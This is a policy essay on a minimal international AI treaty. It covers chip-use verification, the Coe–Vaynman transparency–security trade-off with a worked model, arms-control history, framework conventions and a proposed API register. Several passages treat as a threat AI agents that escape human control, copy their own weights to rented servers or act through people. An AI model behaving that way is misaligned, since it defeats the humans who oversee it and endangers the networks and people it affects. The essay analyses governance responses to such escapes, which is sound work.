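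*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check declared work without trusting the chips. A device at the edge of the data centre would record a coded fingerprint of everything that went in or out, and the owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. The design is still schematic.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that all checks on how chips are used cover only monitored chips. A country could therefore do its sensitive research on a small secret cluster and use the monitored one for work it is willing to declare.

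None of this equipment is likely to reveal that a company has covered up an incident or misdescribed how its staff use an unreleased model. Other countries depend on victims, journalists, spies and employees willing to talk to find that out. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but think their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An escape that harmed nobody outside the company would probably stay secret if only a dozen loyal employees knew about it.

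## How much a state can disclose without weakening itself

Checks that make a report believable can also expose things the treaty does not cover. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees how its owner guards the building, and a power record that confirms one training run also shows when the operator is busiest. Information that reassures a rival can therefore help that rival in a conflict or an arms race, a problem political scientists call the transparency–security trade-off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. The paper's model is about limits, so it fits a minimal treaty only with some changes, but it shows why a country may be right to keep some things hidden.

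### Why a country with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Much of this spending cancels out, because rivals that both arm may end up about as strong relative to each other as before. Both would be better off agreeing to hold back. Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, doesn't fully explain why they don't, because a country that wanted to prove its honesty could let its rival look around until the rival was satisfied.

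In their model, a "watched" country might arm in secret, and a "watcher" wants to prevent this. The watcher can attack or build up its own forces, both of which are expensive. Or it can offer the watched country a better share of whatever they are disputing, in return for a promise not to arm. The deal can last only if the watcher is likely enough to notice cheating. The watcher must also not learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or winning an arms race than by keeping its own promise.

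If monitoring revealed only cheating, the two countries could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon was, even with imperfect monitoring. The other information the monitoring country learns can make a deal impossible.

An honest country has a reason to refuse inspection if inspectors would expose its weaknesses. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal the watched country stays closed even though everyone already knows that it is arming. It does so to hide its weaknesses, since it has no secret programme to protect. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of cheating.

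### The floor and the ceiling

Suppose first that the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites. A deal then holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | What a benefit in the next period is worth today, as a fraction of its full value |
| λ | The chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds |
| τ | The chance that the watcher notices an effort that has not yet succeeded |
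| S | What the two countries together gain from having a deal |
| k | What one period's effort costs the watched country |
| W | What conflict is worth to the watched country once it has armed |
| V | What the watched country can expect if the watcher catches it and the deal ends |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the improvement in the country's position, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the cheat risks. The watcher can reward good behaviour with at most S, and it withdraws the reward if it discovers the cheating. It does so if the effort succeeds, because in the model a country with a new weapon shows it off to get a better bargain, or if the effort fails and the watcher notices. The chance of discovery is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ).

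If τ is too low, the watched country can raise it by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting on itself. The first condition still applies, with a lower V if the watcher has gained an advantage. But there is now a second condition:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here A is the value of conflict to the watcher, given everything it has learned, and N is what the watched country can expect without a deal. The right-hand side is everything the two countries have to share, now and later. The left-hand side combines the current period with what each could get by openly breaking the deal, the watcher by attacking and the watched country by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. If the left-hand side is larger, no division will keep both countries in the deal. The first condition sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the second sets a maximum, because A rises as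 the watcher learns more.

### An invented case

Suppose two countries have 1 unit of value to divide in each period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so all the periods together are worth 10 units today. Trying to arm uses up 0.1 units and succeeds one time in five. Conflict is worth 5 units to the watching country. It is worth 3 units to the watched country if that country is unarmed and 9 if it has armed.

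Without a deal there will be conflict, because a watcher that let the other side arm in peace could expect only about 4.2 units. Conflict would destroy 2 of the 10 units, so S is 2. The first condition becomes

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 2 ≥ −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (9 − 3)

and τ must be at least 0.43. If the watcher's spies and satellites manage only 0.3, a deal requires the watched country to open up.

If each unit of added detection raises the value of conflict by g for the watcher and lowers it by g for the watched country, then at g = 2, raising detection from 0.3 to 0.5 shifts each value by 0.4. Conflict is then worth 5.4 to the watcher and 2.6 to the watched country.

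| g | Lowest detection that deters cheating | Highest detection that is safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | No maximum | A deal at any level from 0.43 up |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.76 | A deal is possible |
| 3.7 | 0.54 | 0.55 | A deal is barely possible |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.48 | No deal |

With these numbers, the watcher would rather break the deal once it gains more than about 0.91 units. At g = 5, it gains that much when detection reaches 0.48, well before cheating becomes unattractive. The minimum detection needed to make cheating unattractive also rises with g, because a country that has exposed its weaknesses has more to gain from a new weapon.

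Better satellites would help a lot. If the watcher could reach a detection level of 0.4 on its own, instead of 0.3, a deal would be possible even at g = 5, with detection between about 0.48 and 0.58. Inspectors would then have less to add, so the watched country would need to expose less.

The model assumes that both sides know all the numbers, but no government can measure g, and governments may disagree about the numbers. If the host refuses inspections because it thinks they would badly weaken it, but the other side thinks they would do little harm, the other side will see the refusal as a sign of guilt.

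### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed the programmes continued. The United States had little ability to check this on its own. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors learned about important parts of its weapons work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

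But inspections were dangerous for Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid weapons programmes also handled his personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have shown how his guards protected him. Most of the obstruction concerned these sites. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior Americans took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

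Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened up and there would have been no war. The first claim is convincing, but the second assumes that Washington cared more about the weapons than about removing Saddam, which its support for coups makes less certain.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Checking limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, which Britain refused.

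Britain was hiding its own weakness. The head of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if French inspectors saw how little Britain had. A country may therefore need to hide things from its friends as well as its rivals. The same could be true of a government that had exaggerated its progress in AI.

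The CIA noted in 1951 that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. By the time of the SALT I talks, which produced an agreement in 1972, satellites had improved enough to count missile silos, so inspectors weren't needed. Missiles had also become easier to distinguish from civilian space rockets, which was probably another reason inspectors weren't needed.

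The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. In the second round of talks it asked for access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

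This last detail is a reason for some caution about the whole theory. Officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can claim to be worried about spies, and much of the evidence consists of what officials said. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly matters if Coe and Vaynman have judged these cases correctly. But they chose the cases for their variety, so we can't infer from them how often the trade-off stops a treaty.

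### Technology that is everywhere and looks civilian

Warships were easy to limit because outsiders can tell them from civilian ships. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why some technologies are harder to control than others, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises their argument. If outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses, they need closer monitoring to be sure that nobody is cheating. If the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely, monitoring exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. In the invented case, the first problem reduces how much a watcher can detect alone, and the second raises g.

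A technology may still be controllable if it has only one of two problems: its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, or inspecting it would expose unrelated secrets. It is hard to tell whether an enrichment plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material, but nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Biotechnology has both problems, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and may be in a factory full of trade secrets.

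Both problems also affected the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s and 1980s. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Inspectors might have settled the matter, but the United States feared they would learn too much about its other satellites.

AI in general resembles biotechnology in both respects, and Katzke and Futerman think attempts to control all of it would probably fail. The computing clusters that train frontier models are less clear-cut, because they are fairly easy to find but the same cluster may do commercial work one day and intelligence analysis the next.

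### Reciprocal warning and the 1963 dispute

A treaty that requires warnings is less demanding than one that imposes a cap, so it might be workable even where disclosure does more to weaken a state. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a bargain of this kind between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, any training run above an agreed size on the chips covered by the agreement. Developers could still build models of any size. The companies involved would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong.

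Daley thinks both governments might accept this if each expected the other to keep developing AI and neither expected a small lead to last. Each would then have less reason to make expensive emergency preparations against a surprise. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent and decisive would have no reason to give its rival the warnings that the rival would very much want.

He also points out that technical evidence cannot determine how much doubt governments should accept. His example is the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In July 1962, according to a note in Hillenbrand's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that the American proposal would create a "legalised system of international espionage".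 According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, August 8, between Rusk and Dobrynin*, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador the following month that Washington did not understand this preoccupation and could arrange inspections that ruled out spying. Washington misjudged Saddam's fears in much the same way forty years later.

The two sides then argued over the number of inspections. According to the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, a Soviet diplomat read aloud a memorandum saying that Khrushchev would allow no more than two or three, and only by invitation. Soviet officials said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four, but the Americans insisted that he had said eight to ten. According to the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*, a member of the Soviet mission checked the figure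 after the meeting, and an American official confirmed it. By then the United States was asking for seven.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections and told American and British negotiators that he would not accept even one. Harriman, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, reports that Khrushchev compared their assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping somebody in the room with the cat, Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

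As Daley notes, nobody had calculated that three inspections were too few or that seven were enough. Other disagreements remained, so compromising on the number might not have produced a treaty. But uncertainty about how many inspections were needed gave opponents of the ban an argument against almost any number. They could point out, for example, that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle the signal. They assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the test secret. Opponents of an AI agreement could argue similarly about small hidden clusters or a training run divided among several countries.

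### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

A monitor checking a training run might ask how many chips it uses, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the answers, a rival could work out how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work. Even if the monitor only confirmed that each declared run took place, the confirmations would show how often a company trains new models. A rival could combine this information with satellite pictures, job advertisements and publications. It could also store the data and analyse them again in five years with better AI, so a cautious government has to consider what future systems might find.

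Daley thinks these fears could reinforce themselves. A government worried about spying restricts what monitors can see, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this uncertainty to demand closer monitoring, which makes the first government more worried about spying. Better AI analysis makes cheating easier to detect but also reveals more secrets from the same data.

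In the invented case, suppose new tools raised the watcher's unaided detection from 0.3 to 0.4, but also raised g from 2 to 5. The range of detection that supports a deal would shrink from 0.47–0.76 to 0.48–0.58, making agreement harder even though the watcher had become better at catching cheats.

Vaynman had already argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that some monitoring tools make agreements more likely and others make them less likely. Small satellites help because they work from outside a country's borders and would be operating anyway. AI makes agreements less likely when rivals use it to analyse what inspectors collect, because the host can't tell how much an unfamiliar algorithm will find. The host needs what she calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what the other side collects and to verify that the limit works. It can fix a camera's direction and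 resolution, but with a human inspector it can decide only where he goes, not where he looks or what he remembers. An old and well-understood instrument may therefore be more acceptable than a better one whose abilities are secret.

Daley's loop is plausible, but it is inferred from past arms control, and no AI agreement has yet gone through it. Governments can also get out of such a loop, as they did in the missile talks of the 1980s. The United States reduced its demands in the second round, and both countries accepted inspections they knew would miss some violations.

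### Separating the signal from the secret

The best remedy is to design the monitoring so that it reveals what the treaty requires and very little else, as the sensor at the missile plant was meant to do. Daley calls this "filterability". He wants the technical body to specify what each tool can reveal, test how much leaks when a rival asks repeatedly or combines sources, limit how long anybody keeps the data, and let the host check all of this. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Daley calls it a conjecture that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a state's intelligence service, and nobody has shown that it would.

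Existing designs solve only part of the problem. For example, the network recorder in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would supply only raw evidence of how the chips were used. A monitor would still have to establish that the work matched its owner's declaration and that the agreement allowed it.

In principle, a trusted third party could also look at everything and tell the other members only whether a country had complied. But Coe and Vaynman warn that a host may doubt the monitor's impartiality or expect its rival to infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. An AI treaty's secretariat would face the same suspicion, especially if most people with the right expertise had worked for American or Chinese companies.

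Joint testing of monitoring methods before negotiations might help. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests later adopted. AI changes too fast for that, so Daley suggests short exercises that could start unofficially or in each country separately. The exercises should also measure how quickly monitors detect a training run, because detection gives no warning if the developer has already finished and copied the model.

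### Whether superintelligence is easier to control

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a treaty against building superintelligence than about controls on AI in general. They expect that such a project would need the largest data centres, so outsiders could distinguish it from ordinary civilian work. The economy would not depend on the project until somebody completed it. Governments could also protect many of their secrets by training models away from the sites where the military runs its AI. On this view, g would be low.

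They add that countries would tolerate more exposure because avoiding a race would benefit them so much. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even quite poor monitoring could provide that much confidence.

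The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. An American government that expected to win the race, keep control of its superintelligence and dominate China might value racing alone at more than 10, and then no amount of monitoring would make it want to hold back. Daley allows that a decisive advantage might be worth having, in which case Daley's hypothetical leader refuses to give warnings. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, think that pursuing such an advantage would probably bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home, so a well-informed leader would not want to try.

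Their claim about a milder trade-off also depends on how companies reach superintelligence. In a footnote they accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. It would be harder still if companies got there by gradually improving the models they already sell. There might then be no separate project to monitor, and inspectors would have to look inside the data centres that serve ordinary customers.

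A minimal treaty would benefit less from this because it would cover frontier models that companies and armed forces already use. Katzke and Futerman expect the trade-off to be severe for such models.

### When the only breach is a false or missing report

A country breaks a minimal treaty only by lying or staying silent. It gains less by cheating than it would under a cap, because it could have built the same model openly.

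A transparency treaty is not necessarily easier to enforce than a cap, because it offers both countries less. A cap might spare them a race, while honest reports only prevent some of the mistakes they would make in one. A country that cheats also has less to lose, since the other side's main response would be to stop sending its own reports.

Under the first condition, these changes can offset each other. In the invented case, suppose the value of the deal falls to a tenth, from 2 units to 0.2, and so does the cost of cheating, which is now the cost of faking records. If the reward for cheating (W − V) also falls to a tenth, from 6 units to 0.6, the detection needed is still 0.43. If the reward falls to 0.3, as it might for an accident that other countries would soon notice anyway, detection of 0.06 is enough. If it falls only to 1, perhaps because the country is hiding a major breakthrough,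 the detection needed rises to 0.93. A duty to report may therefore work well for escaped agents and badly for secret models, even in the same treaty.

Two of the model's assumptions also fit false reports poorly. The first is that a country that has secretly built a weapon eventually wants its rival to know, but a country that has successfully lied about a training run may never want to reveal it. The second is that honest countries never look guilty. Reports are often late or wrong because a ministry is short of staff, as many of the biological weapons reports seem to have been. A treaty that treated every gap as a breach would punish honest members, so members would need a chance to correct a report before anybody retaliated.

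The maximum on monitoring still applies, since Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as monitoring. Filtering also becomes less useful. A country that has agreed to a cap of 500,000 chips can in principle prove that it is below the cap without revealing the exact number. But if it has agreed to report how many chips it has, it must disclose the same number that filtering would keep secret. The main protection is to agree on less detailed reports, for example by rounding to the nearest 100,000 chips.

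Coe and Vaynman also assume that a country already publishes anything it benefits from others knowing. A treaty would then mainly add facts that each government would rather hide and would reveal only in exchange for the other's. Suppose honest reports by both countries prevent misunderstandings that would harm each of them by 0.1 units. If both give away equally valuable secrets, the losses cancel out and both are better off. If the leading country gives away 0.15 units more than it gets back, joining leaves it worse off. Critics of a treaty with China fear this kind of imbalance.

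Governments should find it easiest to exchange facts that prevent a lot of harm and give away little. Good examples are the addresses of the servers that an escaped agent is using and the location of a large data centre that satellites have already photographed. Test results are riskier to share because they show how far ahead a country is, and reports on unreleased models that speed up AI research would be riskier still.

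## Whether a narrow treaty attracts members, holds them and grows

A treaty should be easy to join if it covers only useful facts that members can disclose with little effort. But even with many members, it achieves little if the countries that build frontier models stay out, or if members report only what they already publish. Members also need a reason to keep reporting after the fear that led them to join has faded. Bayer wants her treaty to grow by adding optional protocols on other subjects.

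### Many members or demanding duties

Suppose ten countries own all the world's AI compute. A strict treaty, under which members must report all their large training runs, attracts only the eight smallest, which together own 20% of the compute. They report everything, so the treaty covers 20% of the world's compute. A looser treaty, with exceptions for military and other secret work, attracts the two largest countries, which own 80%. They report 60% of their computing, or 48% of the world's total. The looser treaty covers more than twice as much as the strict one, and would still cover more if the two countries reported just over a quarter of their computing.

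These percentages can mislead, because the two large countries may leave out the training runs that worry everyone else. The treaty also needs many members for its warnings to work, because an escaped agent can rent servers in any country that has a data centre.

Political scientists call the number of members a treaty's breadth. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues were replying to scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment and concluded that punishment hardly matters. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She hears similarly few mistakes at concerts there and in a rival district that has not reduced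 its support for music, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that her own district's orchestras may be playing easier pieces. States likewise choose treaties they expect to have no trouble keeping.

The paper illustrates this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut them, but each gains more if only the other does, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. A country that cheats faces full tariffs again for a while. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. Members of a minimal treaty can punish a cheat mainly by withholding their own reports. The percentages don't apply to AI, but by the same reasoning such a weak punishment would probably sustain only fairly light duties.

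Some of the historical evidence fits the view that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The SALT II nuclear arms treaty allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50–70%, and when countries agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also strengthened the penalties. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, since they made large cuts without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can tell how much the Soviets would have cut without the treaties.

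The share of reports that arrive on time would be a poor measure of an AI treaty's success. If American companies kept publishing the test results they publish now and their government forwarded copies, the United States would comply fully, but other members would learn nothing new. A better measure would be the number of reports containing something that other members didn't already know.

Gilligan (2004) questions whether states must choose between a treaty with many members and one with deep commitments. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, and its founders did not seem to mind whether all of them favoured stable exchange rates. The postwar trade agreement, the GATT, admitted some of the most protectionist countries in the world. Gilligan argues that the trade-off need not arise if members can accept different levels of duty. An AI treaty could easily allow this,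 because a reporting threshold based on compute would make the United States and China report far more than Uruguay. Small countries could then join with few duties, but the deeper duties would be no more attractive to the two countries that had to bear them.

A narrow treaty may also become harder to deepen as it gains members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether this happened to the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, which usually decided by consensus. The stalled talks on verifying the biological weapons ban are an example of this danger.

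A treaty can begin with the states that want the most cooperation and admit others in stages. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) recommend this in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, using evidence from the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The approach would be awkward for AI because many of the countries keenest on a treaty own little compute, so the founding members could write reporting rules that would apply to hardly any of them.

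### Starting with a general treaty and adding protocols

A framework convention sets broad duties first and leaves the details to protocols. According to Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), it normally states its objectives, creates general but binding duties, and sets up a secretariat and a regular conference of members to negotiate the rest. Usually only members of the convention can join its protocols. Some conventions are more specific from the start. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, regulated transport in detail but left liability for a later protocol.

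Villalobos and Maas feared that countries would split between two rival AI treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on one about model safety, while China and developing countries agreed on another with strong benefit sharing. A general treaty could include both groups before they were ready to settle the details. It would also keep precise rules for a fast-changing technology out of a text that might take decades to amend.

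The method has worked at very different speeds, as the dates that Villalobos and Maas collected show.

| Convention and year it came into force | Later agreement and year it came into force | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, 1988 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 | Under 4 months |
| Climate change, 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, 2005 | 11 years |
| Climate change, 1994 | Paris Agreement, 2016 | 22 years |
| Biological diversity, 1993 | Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms, 2003 | 10 years |
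| Biological diversity, 1993 | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, 2014 | 21 years |

The ozone convention that governments signed in Vienna in March 1985 was close to a minimal treaty. They had failed to agree on limits for CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals in fridges and aerosols, so they committed mainly to research, monitoring and exchanging information. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes seemed possible. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production.

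The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for Bayer's hope that a modest treaty will grow. But it also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and China and India joined only after members set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. A minimal AI treaty would have neither a trade penalty nor a fund.

Economists cited by Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol demanded much, because polluters were already prepared to make the early cuts. Most of the reductions came before ratification. But members later tightened the protocol until it phased out CFCs almost completely, so a treaty that demands little at first can still come to demand more.

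The climate convention began with reporting too. It required rich countries to publish their emissions every year and adopt policies to reduce them, but it set no binding limits. Countries published their figures, but the world's emissions kept rising. The Kyoto Protocol finally set limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly blames the delay on the convention's lack of concrete duties.

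AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies do most of the dangerous work. In other respects it is closer to climate change, because a limit on frontier AI would affect the whole economy and companies would have no substitute to sell. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole also showed governments a danger they could measure. An AI accident might do the same, but people could still argue over whether the model or its operator was to blame.

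To avoid a long wait, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention. It would set detailed duties where states already agree and list protocols that they must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. Its conference could also develop simple checks without a new protocol each time. Villalobos and Maas would include outright bans and immediate verification, which go well beyond a minimal treaty, but a narrower treaty could use the same method. For example, members might accept precise rules on incident warnings at once and promise to negotiate a protocol on chip registers within two years.

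A deadline to negotiate cannot make states agree. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, regards the need for a framework convention as a sign of political stalemate. That stalemate will probably remain when talks on the first protocol begin.

### What the Council of Europe gave up for signatures

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has already tried a framework convention on AI. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes how the negotiators accepted weaker terms so that more countries would join. Many EU governments thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They had little to lose from a weaker treaty, because the EU's own AI Act would apply to them anyway.

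The main dispute was whether the convention should cover companies. The EU wanted it to cover them unless a country opted out, while the United States said it could accept binding rules only on how public bodies use AI. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. The final text covers public authorities and the companies that work for them. Each member must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose its own measures if it declares them. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Javadi calls this a "get-out clause" and thinks the United States might otherwise have left the talks.

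The two sides reversed roles on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting rules for their security services. The EU's negotiators had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. The convention exempts national security.

By September 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). They were the EU and 20 countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain. The EU ratified it in May 2026, after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101. In October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratification.

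The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. The convention comes into force more than three months after the last of these, so even if all four ratified in December 2026, it would not be in force until April 2027. The nuclear notification convention took about a month to come into force.

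The negotiators weakened the convention's duties on companies largely to satisfy the United States, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the country will ratify under President Trump. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies anyway. The EU, the convention's first member, will do so through the AI Act, a law it already had, so it will presumably comply very well.

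The concession may still have been worth making, since Canada, Japan and Britain might also have stayed away without it. But negotiators of another treaty could get more in return for such concessions, for example by offering the lighter duties only to countries that ratify within two years.

Javadi would prefer to start with a strong UN treaty that has fewer members, then try to persuade other countries to join. This makes some sense for human rights, because a treaty that restrains the Norwegian government protects Norwegians whether or not the United States joins. It makes much less sense for reports on frontier models, because a treaty without the United States and China would cover only a small part of the world's frontier development, even if its reports were excellent.

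The convention's members will also have to report on how they carry it out. Hoxtell notes that detailed reports could be one of the convention's most useful results but could also scare away countries that have not yet ratified it. This would be a bigger problem for a minimal treaty, in which reporting is most of what members agree to do.

### Why members might stay

Benefit-sharing schemes can withhold chips or money from a member that breaks the rules. A minimal treaty has to rely on weaker incentives, most obviously reciprocity. A country that stops reporting can expect others to stop reporting to it. This works best when what each side wants from the other roughly matches what it gives. By the Paris Peace Forum's figures, the United States has about five times China's compute, so it would have much more to declare and might not mind if the exchange ended.

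Cutting off a member can also hurt the countries that do it. If an escaped agent takes over machines in a country that never sends reports, the other members will still have to warn that country, because they will want it to shut the machines down. They can more easily withhold routine data, such as chip registers, because doing so does not endanger their own networks.

Fear of missing a warning is a weaker incentive to join than it seems. It should matter most to governments with many poorly protected hospitals and few AI experts, but they may expect to hear about a serious attack without joining. Membership would still give them a tested contact who answers at night, and perhaps later reports on what caused the incident.

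Reputation is another possible incentive. According to Downs and Jones, scholars have long argued that states keep agreements partly because others will hesitate to deal with a country that breaks its word. Downs and Jones think the effect is more limited, since a state can have different reputations in different fields. Consistent with their view, the United States and Russia continued to exchange notices of missile tests after Russia suspended New START. A government caught hiding AI incidents might similarly lose trust on AI without losing much elsewhere.

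Access to markets is probably the strongest incentive available, as the history of oil tankers suggests. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged several times the limit, and by some estimates thirty times. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. One study that Downs and colleagues cite describes compliance with the new rule as almost perfect.

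Each port could enforce the tanker rules on its own, and inspectors could check a ship for the required tanks much more easily than they could watch it at sea. An AI treaty could copy this by requiring companies to keep incident logs, test their alarms and have someone on duty to receive warnings. Officials can check those things more easily than they can find an incident that a company has covered up. Members could then bar companies that don't meet these requirements from selling AI services in members' markets. Villalobos and Maas make a broader proposal of this kind. They expect it to influence companies even in countries that don't join, because companies often follow a large market's rules everywhere.

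Members could impose this condition through their own laws, which would keep the treaty minimal. But a country that blocked a leading American model would deprive its businesses of it and might face American tariffs. The EU might take that risk, though most small countries probably would not.

### Bayer's register of AI interfaces

Bayer wants to put new pressure on companies by controlling APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model, usually with an access key that identifies the customer. Her proposed organisation would keep a central register of the APIs that give access to highly capable models. To run such an API, a company would have to sign a contract to meet basic ethical standards and enforce them on its customers. Member states could check compliance through audits, licences or conditions in cloud contracts, and anyone who broke the rules could lose their access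 keys.

The idea comes from ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names through private contracts. If a company refuses ICANN's terms, its web addresses may stop working. Bayer admits that nothing physical prevents anyone from setting up more APIs, so her bottleneck would exist only in law. That makes it much weaker than ICANN's, because an unregistered model still works for the person running it, while a web address is useless unless other people's computers recognise it.

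The register would be most useful against a customer who misuses a commercial model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already restrict what customers may do, but a hacker banned by one company can open an account with another. If companies shared their bans through the register, others could refuse the hacker too.

It would do much less about models that anyone can download. A model with 2 trillion parameters, about the size at which China's proposed export controls would begin, takes up roughly a terabyte when compressed to four bits per parameter. It would fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips, but running it properly would take a few more. At the 2025 price that MIRI's team uses, 16 such chips cost around $500,000, and a criminal group could rent them for much less. The group would not need a key that someone could suspend. Cloud companies could refuse to host unregistered models, but that would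 not stop a group with its own chips.

The register would also not cover models that companies and armies run privately, and an agent that had copied its own weights to rented servers would not need a key either. The register is therefore weakest against an AI that has escaped human control, the danger on which Bayer bases her treaty.

Bayer anticipates part of this objection. She accepts that a superintelligence with no API could still act through people, and that several connected narrow systems could do as much harm as a single general one. She argues that the register would still make malicious attacks considerably harder, because people usually reach public models through public APIs. Ordinary customers do, but well-funded attackers have the means and motive to run a model themselves.

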